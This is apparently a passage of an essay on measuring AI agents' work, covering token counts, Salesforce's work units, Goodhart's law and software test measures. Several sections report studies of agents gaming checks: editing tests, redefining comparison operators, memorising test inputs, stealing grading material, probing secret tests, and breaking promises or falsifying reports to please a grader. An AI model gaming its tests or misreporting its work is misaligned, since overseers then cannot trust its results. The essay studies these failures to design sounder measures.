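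Luria's argument is the most convincing of the three. A token count shows who has never tried the tools, which is useful while a company is introducing them. But a leaderboard is badly designed for that purpose because it draws attention to the 250 heaviest users rather than to those who use the tools least and need encouragement.

### Salesforce's Agentic Work Unit

Salesforce, which sells customer relationship software, also counted tokens at first. Salesforce (2025) announced in the headline of its results for the quarter to October 2025 that Agentforce, its platform for AI agents, had passed 3.2 trillion tokens. A few months later, Salesforce's *The Agentic Work Unit* criticized tokens for measuring only "how much an AI talks" and introduced a different unit. It defines an Agentic Work Unit, or AWU, as "one discrete task accomplished by an AI agent", which can be a prompt processed, a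 reasoning chain completed or a tool invoked.

The new unit is better than tokens in one respect. When an agent calls a tool to update a customer's record, it makes a change somebody may have wanted, whereas it can use tokens rereading its own history without changing anything. But processing a prompt or calling a tool is usually one step in a task, and the number of steps depends on the agent's design.

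Suppose that a customer asks to move a delivery to Friday. One agent has a single tool that finds the order and changes the date. Another has six tools, which find the customer, find the order, read the current date, list the free slots, write the new date and confirm the change. If each prompt and each tool call counts as one AWU, and we leave out reasoning chains to keep the sum simple, the totals are:

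| What the agent does | Prompts | Tool calls | AWUs | Deliveries moved to Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes one combined call | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Makes six separate calls | 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Makes six calls and repeats one that failed | 1 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Makes six calls but writes the wrong date | 1 | 6 | 7 | 0 |

Splitting the job into six calls raises the count from 2 to 7, even though the customer gets the same delivery. A failed call also adds to the count, and writing the wrong date does not lower it. Salesforce may exclude some of these cases in practice, but its published definition has no rule for failed or repeated calls.

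Salesforce also expects AWUs and tokens to diverge over time, which it interprets as more work for less cost. But splitting a job into more calls can make them diverge too. If the agent makes several of its six calls in one round, the model reads the history only once for all of them, so tokens per AWU may fall even though the agent has done nothing more for the customer.

The reported totals have grown fast. Salesforce counted 771 million AWUs in the quarter to January 2026, and its *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?* gives 1.6 billion for the next quarter. But some of the figures are inconsistent. At the launch, Salesforce had reported 2.4 billion AWUs to date. Adding 1.6 billion makes 4.0 billion, but the later page gives 3.8 billion. AWUs from customer service agents went from 129 million to 232 million, a rise of 80%, but the page reports 66%. Both gaps are too large to come from rounding,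 so Salesforce probably revised some of its earlier figures.

In December 2026, Salesforce reported 7.2 billion AWUs for its latest quarter and 4 billion for the one before. *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026) describes the 4 billion as "recalibrated", and *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (EconoTimes, 2026) calls it restated. If the method had changed, Salesforce was right to restate the earlier quarter so that the two could be compared. But outsiders can't use the older totals to work out a longer trend unless they know what Salesforce changed.

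The same results left out Agentforce's revenue, which Salesforce had published in each of the previous four quarters. Faisal points out that this revenue had still been rising, and that it is becoming harder to separate because Salesforce increasingly bundles agents into its ordinary software licences. Whatever the reason for the omission, investors lost the more informative number. Revenue measures the worth of agents imperfectly, but it rises only if customers agree to pay more, while AWUs can rise because an agent makes more calls per job.

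The same doubt applies to other counts of calls. In August, Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff said that use of the company's applications was "exploding" because calls from agents had risen sixfold (Millward, 2026, *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’*). Customers might have given agents six times as many jobs, or the agents might have made six times as many calls per job.

### Controlling costs and finding waste

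Token counts are most useful for controlling costs. An organisation needs separate counts for fresh input, cached input and output, and needs to compare runs of similar tasks on the same model. The cheapest and most expensive of four runs typically differ by a factor of two, so an alert at twice the usual cost would probably go off so often that people would stop reading it. An alert at ten times the usual cost would be rarer and more likely to indicate a real problem.

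Repeated views and edits of the same file are another warning sign, and software can count them while the agent is running. Somebody then has to look at the run, because an agent may have a good reason to reread a file it has just changed. A rise in tool calls can also be a warning sign. If the average number of calls to move a delivery rises from one to six after an update, the team that runs the agent should find out why.

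But an unusually low count can be a bad sign. In the study by Bai and colleagues, the cheapest runs succeeded slightly less often than the second cheapest. An agent that glances at one file and wrongly reports the bug as fixed uses very few tokens and makes very few calls, so a manager who saw only those two numbers would think it efficient.

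## What makes a measure hard to game?

Employees at Meta and Amazon could climb a leaderboard by giving AI agents pointless work. Economists studied similar problems long before AI agents existed, usually by asking how an employer should pay a worker whose output it can only partly measure. They call the worker the "agent" and the employer the "principal", but this section uses "worker" and "employer" to avoid confusion with AI agents.

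### Rewarding one part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of its examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills the tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

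Their model shows when such critics are right. Suppose a builder is content to work 40 hours a week for a flat fee and doesn't mind how he divides the hours. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not how much care the builder takes over details. With only the flat fee, the builder will divide the hours as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, only the hours spent on speed earn extra, so the builder spends all of them on speed. If a careless job is worth nothing to the homeowner, it is best to offer no bonus.

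This result holds even for a builder who doesn't mind risk, whereas earlier theory had mostly explained weak incentives by workers' dislike of risk. It depends on care being essential and on the builder being able to shift attention freely between tasks. More generally, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a bonus for one task becomes less desirable as the tasks competing with it become harder to measure. Strong incentives can work well in narrow jobs. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, cites a car windscreen installation firm whose output rose after it began paying by the piece.

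Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest. An organisation with many AI agents could do this easily. One agent might convert old code to a new format, where tests catch most mistakes, while another drafts designs for people to judge. But some tasks cannot be separated. For example, fixing a bug and keeping the code readable are part of the same edit.

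### Paying for the wrong action

A measure can also rise because of actions that create no value at all. The economist George Baker analysed this problem in 1992, and Gibbons sets out a simple version with two actions, a₁ and a₂. Leaving out chance, the value to the employer and the measure are:

value = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

measure = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂

If the cost of each action to the worker rises with its square, the best bonus per unit of the measure is:

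bonus = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²)

The numerator is large when the actions that raise the measure also raise the value, and the denominator is large when the measure is easy to change.

Suppose, for example, that a company pays a worker for every ticket closed. Fixing a bug closes one ticket and is worth $100, while opening and closing a pointless ticket counts just as much and is worth nothing. Fixing n bugs costs the worker 5n² dollars' worth of effort, so each fix is harder than the last. The worker keeps going until the next ticket would cost more effort than the bonus is worth:

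| Cost of faking | Bonus per ticket | Bugs fixed | Fake tickets | Value | Cost of effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faking is impossible | $100 | 10 | 0 | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| Same as fixing | $100 | 10 | 10 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Same as fixing | $50 | 5 | 5 | $500 | $250 | $250 |
| A quarter of fixing | $100 | 10 | 40 | $1,000 | $2,500 | −$1,500 |
| A quarter of fixing | $20 | 2 | 8 | $200 | $100 | $100 |

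The $50 and $20 bonuses are the best for their cases. In the formula, f₁ is 100, f₂ is 0 and g₁ is 1. The value of g₂ is 1 when faking costs as much as fixing and 2 when it costs a quarter as much. The net gain is the total that the employer and the worker can split between them. In the fourth row, the worker closes 50 tickets instead of ten, so a manager watching the count would see it rise fivefold even though the worker fixed the same ten bugs. If faking cost a hundredth as much as fixing, the best bonus would be about $1, and paying it would achieve almost nothing.

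A measure can correlate closely with the value wanted and still be unsafe to reward. In Gibbons's example, a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price may rise and fall together with the business cycle, but managers paid on earnings may still neglect the long run, which the share price also reflects. Similarly, a company might find that customers were happiest in months when staff closed many tickets, and still get fake tickets once it paid staff for closing tickets.

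### Four ways a measure fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can stop tracking a goal under optimization pressure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure comes from picking the highest score when scores contain error. Suppose an agent attempts a task 100 times, and both the true quality of its attempts and the grader's errors follow bell curves with a standard deviation of ten points. On average, the top-scoring attempt will score about 35 points above the mean but be only about 18 points better, because picking the top score selects for lucky errors as well as quality. More attempts would still help here. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. If a grader occasionally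 gives nonsense a thousand points, then with enough attempts the top-scoring one will almost certainly be nonsense.

In extremal failure, the measure moves outside the range in which it used to work. A human reviewer who leaves 20 comments on a pull request may well have been more careful than one who leaves five, but an agent that leaves 400 has probably made the review useless, since nobody will read them all. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure because behaviour can change sharply as a system is scaled up.

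Causal failure occurs when somebody changes the measure without changing what used to make it informative. For example, projects with detailed change logs may have fewer bugs because careful teams both write detailed logs and make fewer mistakes. If a manager tells agents to write a detailed log for every project, the logs will become more detailed but the teams will be no more careful.

Adversarial failure occurs when someone or something with a different goal games the measure, as the Meta employees did when they kept agents running to raise their token counts. AI agents also game measures. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both models learned to edit the test files, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

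The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful. This is fair, since Manheim and Garrabrant say that adversaries can work through any of the other three mechanisms. The distinctions are still practical because the remedies differ. Scoring the winning attempt again with a fresh grader shows how much of its lead was luck, and a trial on randomly chosen projects would show whether change logs reduce bugs, but neither would stop an agent from editing the tests.

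### From employees to AI agents

AI agents are under pressure to score well even though nobody pays them a bonus. Developers train models on tasks that software grades, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely to recur. Companies then keep the models and instructions that do best on their own measures, and may run an agent several times and use the top-scoring attempt. The arithmetic of bugs and fake tickets roughly applies here if we replace the bonus with the weight a company gives the score. But an agent can fake work much more easily than a person can, because it can open a thousand tickets without getting tired, and the company pays for the tokens.

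The builder's flat fee worked because people will do some decent work without a bonus. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is to leave a doubtful measure out of training and selection, which works only if the model has already learned to work carefully on things nobody scores.

Counting only the best of many attempts also rewards erratic work. Suppose one AI agent always scores 70, while another scores 40 or 90 with equal probability. If the best of five attempts counts, the erratic agent scores higher 97% of the time, although its average is only 65. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) studies a worker who can freely make results more variable, and shows how an employer should shape pay to deter such gambling.

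Keeping the scoring rule secret may help less with AI agents than it does with people. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) show in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* that hiding which of two tasks will earn more can lead workers to divide their effort more evenly, because those who dislike risk hedge between the tasks. A model trained to maximise its average score has no reason to hedge, since a coin toss between two sets of scoring weights gives it the same expected score as the average of the two sets. Hiding the questions themselves should be more useful, for the same reason that schools set unseen exams.

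Reputation also restrains agents less than it restrains human workers. Gibbons points out that informal agreements between firms last only if each side has a reputation worth protecting. The company that sells an agent has a reputation, but the agent has no career to damage by cheating on one task. A human engineer might refuse to delete a failing test because it would be unprofessional, but an agent will refuse for that reason only if its training has instilled the norm.

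### Do models learn to please the grader?

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Working out what the grader rewards is useful on almost any task, so a model might learn to do that instead of what its developers intended. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research call this reward-seeking.

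Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Telling a model in its instructions that the grader wants something else is an unreliable test, since the model may recognise it as one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes changing the model's beliefs instead, by training it further on invented articles, memos and textbooks that presented a false claim as fact.

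They made two copies of each model and taught them opposite beliefs. One copy might learn that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership wants double ones, and the other would learn the reverse. In an invented example, if the first copy used single quotation marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents had to give the two parties opposing preferences, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing.

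The researchers applied this method to four snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

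| Snapshot | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late snapshot broke its promise about 87% of the time before it learned anything from the documents, which would make sense if it already assumed the grader cared about finishing the task. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, produced the same pattern.

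The researchers checked the method on Redwood's test-editing models. Learning to cheat had raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The method worked less well on a model trained to please users, which still favoured the grader slightly on three of four sets of tasks.

This is good evidence that training on scores can make a model more responsive to its grader. Biases in the invented documents could distort the size of a single gap, but they do not explain why the gap grew between snapshots. The results are weaker evidence of how often finished products behave this way, because they come mainly from short coding tasks and a single training run without safety training. Finished models do sometimes target the checker. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, in which the model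 hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal information about a secret set of tests.

### Four questions for any measure

The theory and the experiments suggest four questions to ask before rewarding a measure:

1. What does it cost to raise the number falsely? In Baker's model, this cost relative to that of real work determines how much weight the measure can bear.
2. Can the agent see or touch the checker? An agent that can read the tests can write code that passes only those tests, and one that can edit them needn't fix anything.
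3. How late does the truth emerge? Gibbons recounts that managers at the food company Heinz, who earned bonuses only if profits rose each year, shifted the timing of shipments and paid early for services. An agent can similarly close tickets this month and leave code that is expensive to change next year.
4. Can an independent source confirm the result? The source has to confirm that the work was useful, since a provider's bill can confirm a token count exactly without showing whether the tokens achieved anything.

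Token counts and Salesforce's work units do badly on the first question. Cognition's estimated hours are harder to inflate, because somebody usually has to merge the work. But Devin produces much of the record that the estimator uses, and a bug in merged work may take months to appear.

A measure that is easy to game can still help spot problems, as token counts help find runaway costs. But by Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, the company should give such a measure little or no weight when deciding which agents to keep or which behaviour to train.

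## Which measures of agents' output hold up?

Instead of counting hours and tokens, an organisation can count what its agents deliver, such as lines of code, passed tests, accepted changes, changes that still work months later, or users who benefit. The measures later in that list are generally harder to fake, but they cost more and take longer to produce results. Most of the evidence comes from software, though customer service offers a useful example of paying for agents by result.

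### Lines of code and pull requests

Lines of code and pull requests cost almost nothing to count, and the totals are available the same day. They measure how much an agent has proposed, but an agent can inflate them for a few cents by padding a file or splitting one change into five pull requests.

The counts can mislead even when nobody games them. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared firms that adopted coding agents at different times, using records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' activity. If one firm adopts agents in January and another in September, the change in the second firm's output that spring is a rough estimate of how the first firm's output would have changed without agents. They measured finished work mainly by the number of issues resolved. An issue is a task tracked in a program such as Jira, and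 it counts as resolved once the code is in use.

The study's estimates changed between the August 2026 version and the November version, which Woodruff (2026) summarises in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The August review figures below come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the study.

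| After firms adopted agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms studied | 718 | 655 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Issues resolved | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

In the November figures, each resolved issue came with about 27% more code and 19% more pull requests than before. The August version put the rise in resolved issues at no more than 12%. The November estimate is just above that limit, so the exact figure is unreliable. In both versions, the amount of code grew much faster than the number of resolved issues.

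Much of the difference became extra work for reviewers, who asked for changes on about 25% of pull requests in the August version, up from 13%. A manager who reported the rise in pull requests as a rise in productivity would have counted work that reviewers sent back.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Three generations of AI tools, ending with autonomous agents, together raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. Pipeline Mag reports larger increases in commits and projects, from a sample of over 500,000 developers, but the same 30% increase in releases.

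### What the firm data leave open

Because agents were not assigned to firms at random, Chen and Stratton have to assume that early adopters would otherwise have followed the same path as firms that adopted late or never. A firm that bought agents because it was starting a large new product would break this assumption, since its code would grow well before it finished anything. They reply that the timing of adoption depends largely on legal approval, security checks and pilots, whose length varies between firms for reasons that have little to do with growth. That is plausible, but the data cannot prove it.

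It is also unclear why reviewers took longer. Agents' drafts may need more repair than people's. But one engineer told Chen and Stratton that their company had begun requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after outages, and such a rule would slow reviews even if the code were no worse. Longer pull requests are an unlikely explanation, because their size did not change significantly in the August version.

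Issues also vary in size, so the count would understate what teams achieved if they began writing bigger issues once they had agents. Chen and Stratton checked whether issues had grown by predicting how long each would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time. The test is sensible, though it uses predicted human time to check a measure meant to replace human time.

### Visible tests

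A software test runs part of a program on a chosen input and checks the result. Running a full set often takes minutes and costs very little. Visible tests are those an agent can run while it works. They help the agent find its mistakes but also let it write code that works only for those tests.

An even weaker check is whether the code runs. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared agents with chatbots on statistical programming for economics. The agents removed almost all of the loud failures, in which a script crashes or leaves out a result, but only about half of the silent failures, in which a script runs and returns a wrong number. Most of the remaining failures were therefore ones a user would not notice.

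*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far visible tests can overstate the quality of agents' code. It gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and held-out tests, which the agents never saw, checked the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group records, while a held-out test would do both in one query. The written specification required all of this, so a correct program would pass both sets.

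The agents passed nearly all of the visible tests, but Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, had a pass rate 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests. The gap tended to grow with program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The gap was at most 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines. On tasks with more than 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, meaning that a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one. In the most blatant case, an agent asked for a compiler produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

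Zhao and colleagues probably go too far in treating the whole gap as reward hacking, their term for gaming, because an agent can build each feature without gaming the tests and still fail to make the features work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that lack of skill explains a good part of them. Whether the cause is gaming or lack of skill matters to a developer training the model, but a customer who relied on the visible tests would get a broken program either way.

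A high score on very few visible checks can mean almost nothing. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from written requirements, with two visible example cases and six held-out ones for each build. Builds that finished with at least 90 points out of 100 on the visible cases averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. Some drop was expected, because the held-out cases covered requirements that the examples left out. But those requirements were in the written brief, and a customer would have expected the finished agent to meet them.

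### When agents cheat on tests

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) separates deliberate cheating from poor work by using tests that contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail these tests, so an agent's pass rate is its cheating rate. Some agents edited the tests, while others redefined the code's comparison operators so that a wrong answer would count as equal to the right one.

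An agent can also cheat without touching the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists shortcuts such as finding the original pull request or reading details of the fix leaked in a project's history. The final code may then be good, and testing it can't reveal where it came from. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites an audit by Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on real software problems. The auditing model judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. This is not always bad, since an engineer who finds an existing fix saves an employer money. But the score is then weak evidence of how the agent would do on a bug that nobody has fixed.

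Agents seem to cheat most when the task is hard. METR reported in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 that agents had cheated in some of their apparently successful runs on long tasks. According to Rogero, the same report found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate a program without seeing its source code. The model tried elaborate ways to steal the grading material from the testing software.

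These rates come from difficult, automatically scored tests and would be a poor guide to everyday work. Rogero also cites a study of real coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce, which looked for agents that lied about their success or weakened the checks on them. It found both often, but classed only nearly 2% of the sessions as severe. A company that runs thousands of sessions a week would still have dozens of severe cases, and the test results from those sessions might look the same as those from other sessions.

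### Hidden tests

An agent cannot easily memorise or edit tests that it never sees. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) set agents 20 tasks that would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, such as rewriting a large program in another language. Most tasks had visible checks for feedback, but separate hidden checks decided whether the work passed. Agents still tried to exploit the checks or their surroundings in 13.8% of 1,300 runs. That figure includes early steps such as probing the checks, and an AI judge helped to identify the attempts, so the exact rate depends on what counts as an attempt.

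Checks of this quality take a lot of work to build. Each task needed a reference solution written by a person. Desai and colleagues confirmed that the reference solution passed and that an agent that did nothing failed. They then ran about three trials with strong agents and read the logs for ambiguous instructions and broken checks. They also had a separate agent search for ways to pass without doing the work, and fixed any it found. One task, building a tool that helps programmers write Java, has 68,186 hidden checks that compare the agent's version with an existing one.

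Few companies could do this for every change. It makes more sense for repetitive work, where one set of checks can cover hundreds of similar jobs, and for replacing an old system, whose outputs can serve as the correct answers.

Hidden tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that tests taken from old pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. For example, a test might require the exact wording of an error message that the instructions never mentioned. An agent could pass such a test only by luck or by having seen the original solution, so a set with many of these tests would reward memorization.

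Tests also stop being hidden if agents can submit work repeatedly. If a faulty program has a 2% chance of passing, an agent that can make 50 independent faulty attempts and keep any that passes has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions, mentioned earlier, were a more deliberate way of learning about hidden tests.

Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose a stricter procedure for auditing agents that do research. The organisation registers the task, the budget, the scoring rule and the rule for choosing a final result before the agent starts, then freezes the agent's result before anyone sees the final score. Every audit uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if nobody completes it, so the organisation cannot quietly repeat an audit until it passes. The researchers also give fresh agents the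 same starting material without the first agent's experimental results. If one of them reaches the same score, the first agent's experiments were not necessary to reach it.

Even a careful score needs some human checking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual inspection to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. An evaluation should take about a day of computing, but with repairs and these checks it typically takes at least one to two weeks.

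### Acceptance by maintainers

Tests cannot cover everything that makes a change worth having. Maintainers, who look after a project and decide what to merge, also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and will be easy to change later. A piece of work is an accepted result once it passes the check that decides whether it is used, which for most software is a maintainer's decision.

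METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares maintainers' merge decisions with automatic scoring. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI, without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 changes by people that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided agents' acceptance rates by this baseline, so a raw rate of 34% would become 50%.

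After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI-written pull requests that passed the tests. On average, the automatic scores were 24 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rates. Some rejections were about style, but in others the change broke other code or did not fix the original problem. The tests made the opposite mistake, failing a valid fix, less often. Maintainers looked at a small sample of failed attempts on 27 issues and found a valid fix for only one issue.

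METR does not conclude that agents cannot produce acceptable work. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after the first review. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers also worked without some of their usual tools. The study is therefore better evidence about the tests than about what current agents can do.

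At the 68% baseline, maintainers in the study rejected about a third of the human changes, even though all of them had already been merged. They rated most of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so the disagreements were often about finishing touches. A single accept-or-reject decision is therefore a noisy measure of one change, but an average over several hundred changes would be much steadier if many different people made the decisions.

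Acceptance is harder to inflate than a test score because the agent has to convince someone who can ask questions. But an agent could still game it by writing a confident description that hides a weakness, and a company could pressure reviewers until they approve whatever arrives. Woodruff points out that faster approval looks the same on a dashboard whether reviewers understand the changes better or have stopped reading them. A company that rewarded agents for their acceptance rate would have to make sure reviewers had nothing to gain from approving.

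Reviewing mainly takes skilled people's time. In Chen and Stratton's November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, so a company cannot quickly add review capacity by hiring. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms cut coding labour by 22.7% and raised review labour by 43.4%.

### Rework and failure

Rework is the share of accepted changes that somebody has to undo, repair or largely rewrite in the following months. It reveals problems that tests and reviewers missed, such as a fault that appears only under heavy use. Most of the data needed to measure it are already in a project's history and bug reports.

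The delay makes rework easy to miscalculate when output is growing. Suppose 10% of changes need a repair, always two months after they are merged, and a team merges 100 changes in January, 200 in February and 400 in March. In March the team makes ten repairs, all to January's changes. Dividing these by the 400 changes merged in March gives a rework rate of 2.5%, a quarter of the true figure. To avoid this, the team has to follow each month's changes separately and compare them at the same length of time after merging.

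Rework is also easy to hide. A team can record a repair as a new feature, and an agent can fix its own faults in a later change without reporting them. Code that nobody uses never fails, so an agent that produced many useless tools would have a low rework rate. People may also avoid changing code they find hard to understand, in which case the worst code would show the least rework. Somebody other than the agent should therefore classify the repairs, and the rate should cover only code that people use.

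There is little evidence on how well agents' work holds up over time. Woodruff argued that teams with AI ship more faults, but withdrew the claim after reading the November version of Chen and Stratton's study, which found no significant change in bug reports per developer. If code rose by 44% and bug reports did not rise, reported bugs per line must have fallen. But the study has no data on outages, and some faults in code written in mid-2026 would not have surfaced by August. Firms that pay for tracking software may also be more careful than most.

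### Results for the user

The most relevant measures of software are whether people use it and whether it improves their work. The number of releases measures neither, because an app that nobody opens still counts as a release. The 30% rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues found could therefore overstate the benefit to users, or understate it if the new releases were unusually good.

Usage can also be inflated. An app can send needless notifications to bring people back, or a company can require its staff to open an internal tool every morning. When the users are agents, usage counts have the same defect as Salesforce's work units, since one job can produce many calls. Revenue and contract renewals are harder to fake because someone outside the company has to decide to pay.

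A good way to measure a change's benefit is to give it to a random half of users and compare them with the rest. But most single changes have small effects, which are hard to detect. An online shop would need roughly 760,000 visitors in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5.0% to 5.1% in the share of visitors who buy something. A large shop might manage that for a few changes a month, but not for every pull request that its agents write. User results are therefore better for judging a product or a quarter's work than a single change.

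### Paying per resolved case

Customer service is an exception, because each case has its own user and ends within minutes or days. Several companies have therefore tried charging for results. In 2023, Intercom began charging $0.99 per resolution for Fin, its customer service agent. It counted a case as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or left after Fin's last answer without asking for more help.

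The treatment of silent customers decides much of the bill. Some of them leave because they have what they need, while others give up, telephone instead or take their business elsewhere. Suppose that 1,000 customers contact a company. Of these, 200 confirm that the agent helped, 300 ask for a person and 500 leave without a word. The company pays for 700 resolutions, or $693. The price per customer who actually got help depends on how many of the silent customers gave up:

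| Silent customers who gave up | Customers helped | Price per customer helped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 500 | 700 | $0.99 |
| 100 of 500 | 600 | $1.16 |
| 200 of 500 | 500 | $1.39 |
| 300 of 500 | 400 | $1.73 |

(The numbers of customers are invented.) Even the last price could be less than it costs to have a person answer. The larger problem is that the seller earns the same $0.99 whether a customer gets help or gives up. Making it harder to reach a person would lead some customers to stop asking for help, which would raise the number of resolutions. A confident wrong answer could also raise it, and the customer might not discover the mistake for weeks.

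Refusing to count any silent customer would be too harsh on the seller, since satisfied people often close a chat without saying thank you. A fairer contract could require a week's wait and exclude cases where the customer came back with the same problem, including by phone or email. The buyer could also contact a random sample of silent customers, but the result would still be uncertain because many would not reply, and those who did might be unusually angry or pleased.

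The company could avoid relying on replies by sending one customer in twenty, chosen at random, to a person and comparing how many in each group came back within a month or cancelled their accounts. It would have to pay people to answer those cases, but the seller could not change the result by ending conversations sooner, and the buyer could check it against the company's own records.

### Machine-checked proof

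Formal proof checking is a measure of mathematical work that is almost impossible to game. People or agents write a theorem and its proof in a formal language, using a program called a proof assistant. A small program then checks that each step follows from earlier steps and the accepted axioms. Unlike a test, which examines only some inputs, a proof covers every case the theorem describes.

Such checking is most useful for proofs that are too long for people to verify easily. An example is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of the structures that mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The human proof runs to more than 10,000 pages in hundreds of articles.

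If agents wrote a formal version of such a proof, a proof checker could confirm that it was valid without anyone reading it line by line. An agent can study the checker, but knowing how it works does not make an invalid step valid. The agent could exploit a flaw in the checker or slip in an unproved assumption, but others can run the proof through a clean copy of the checker and list the assumptions the proof uses. Whether the proof passes does not depend on its length or the hours spent on it.

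Someone who knows the subject well must still confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. For the classification of finite simple groups, that person would have to check the definition of a finite simple group and of every family on the list. If someone left out a condition, the computer could accept a valid proof of a different theorem. Checking the statement and its definitions is still far less work than reading the whole proof.

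The same problem arises with software, where a proof can show that a program meets a specification. Suppose a company asks for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that specification, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification also has to say that the output contains exactly the same items as the input. An agent under pressure to produce proofs would have a reason to prefer the weaker specification, so the agent that writes the proof should not have the final say on what has to be proved.

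Proof is worth the trouble where a precise statement exists and mistakes are costly, as with encryption or the control software of an aircraft. It is no help in deciding whether a report is persuasive or a screen is easy to use, because nobody can state those aims formally. For most work, an organisation will have to combine cheaper measures, with quick tests on every item and slower checks on some of them:

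| Measure | What it captures | How it can be gamed | Cost | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines and pull requests | Amount proposed | Padding code, splitting changes | Almost none | Same day |
| Visible tests | Behaviour on known cases | Memorising answers, editing tests | Low once written | Minutes |
| Hidden tests | Behaviour on unseen cases | Finding leaked answers, submitting repeatedly | High to build, low to run | Minutes, or weeks with a check for cheating |
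| Acceptance by maintainers | Fitness for use in an expert's judgement | Misleading descriptions, pressure to approve | Skilled people's time | Hours to weeks |
| Absence of rework | Whether accepted work lasts | Relabelling repairs, shipping code nobody uses | Moderate, mostly record-keeping | Months |
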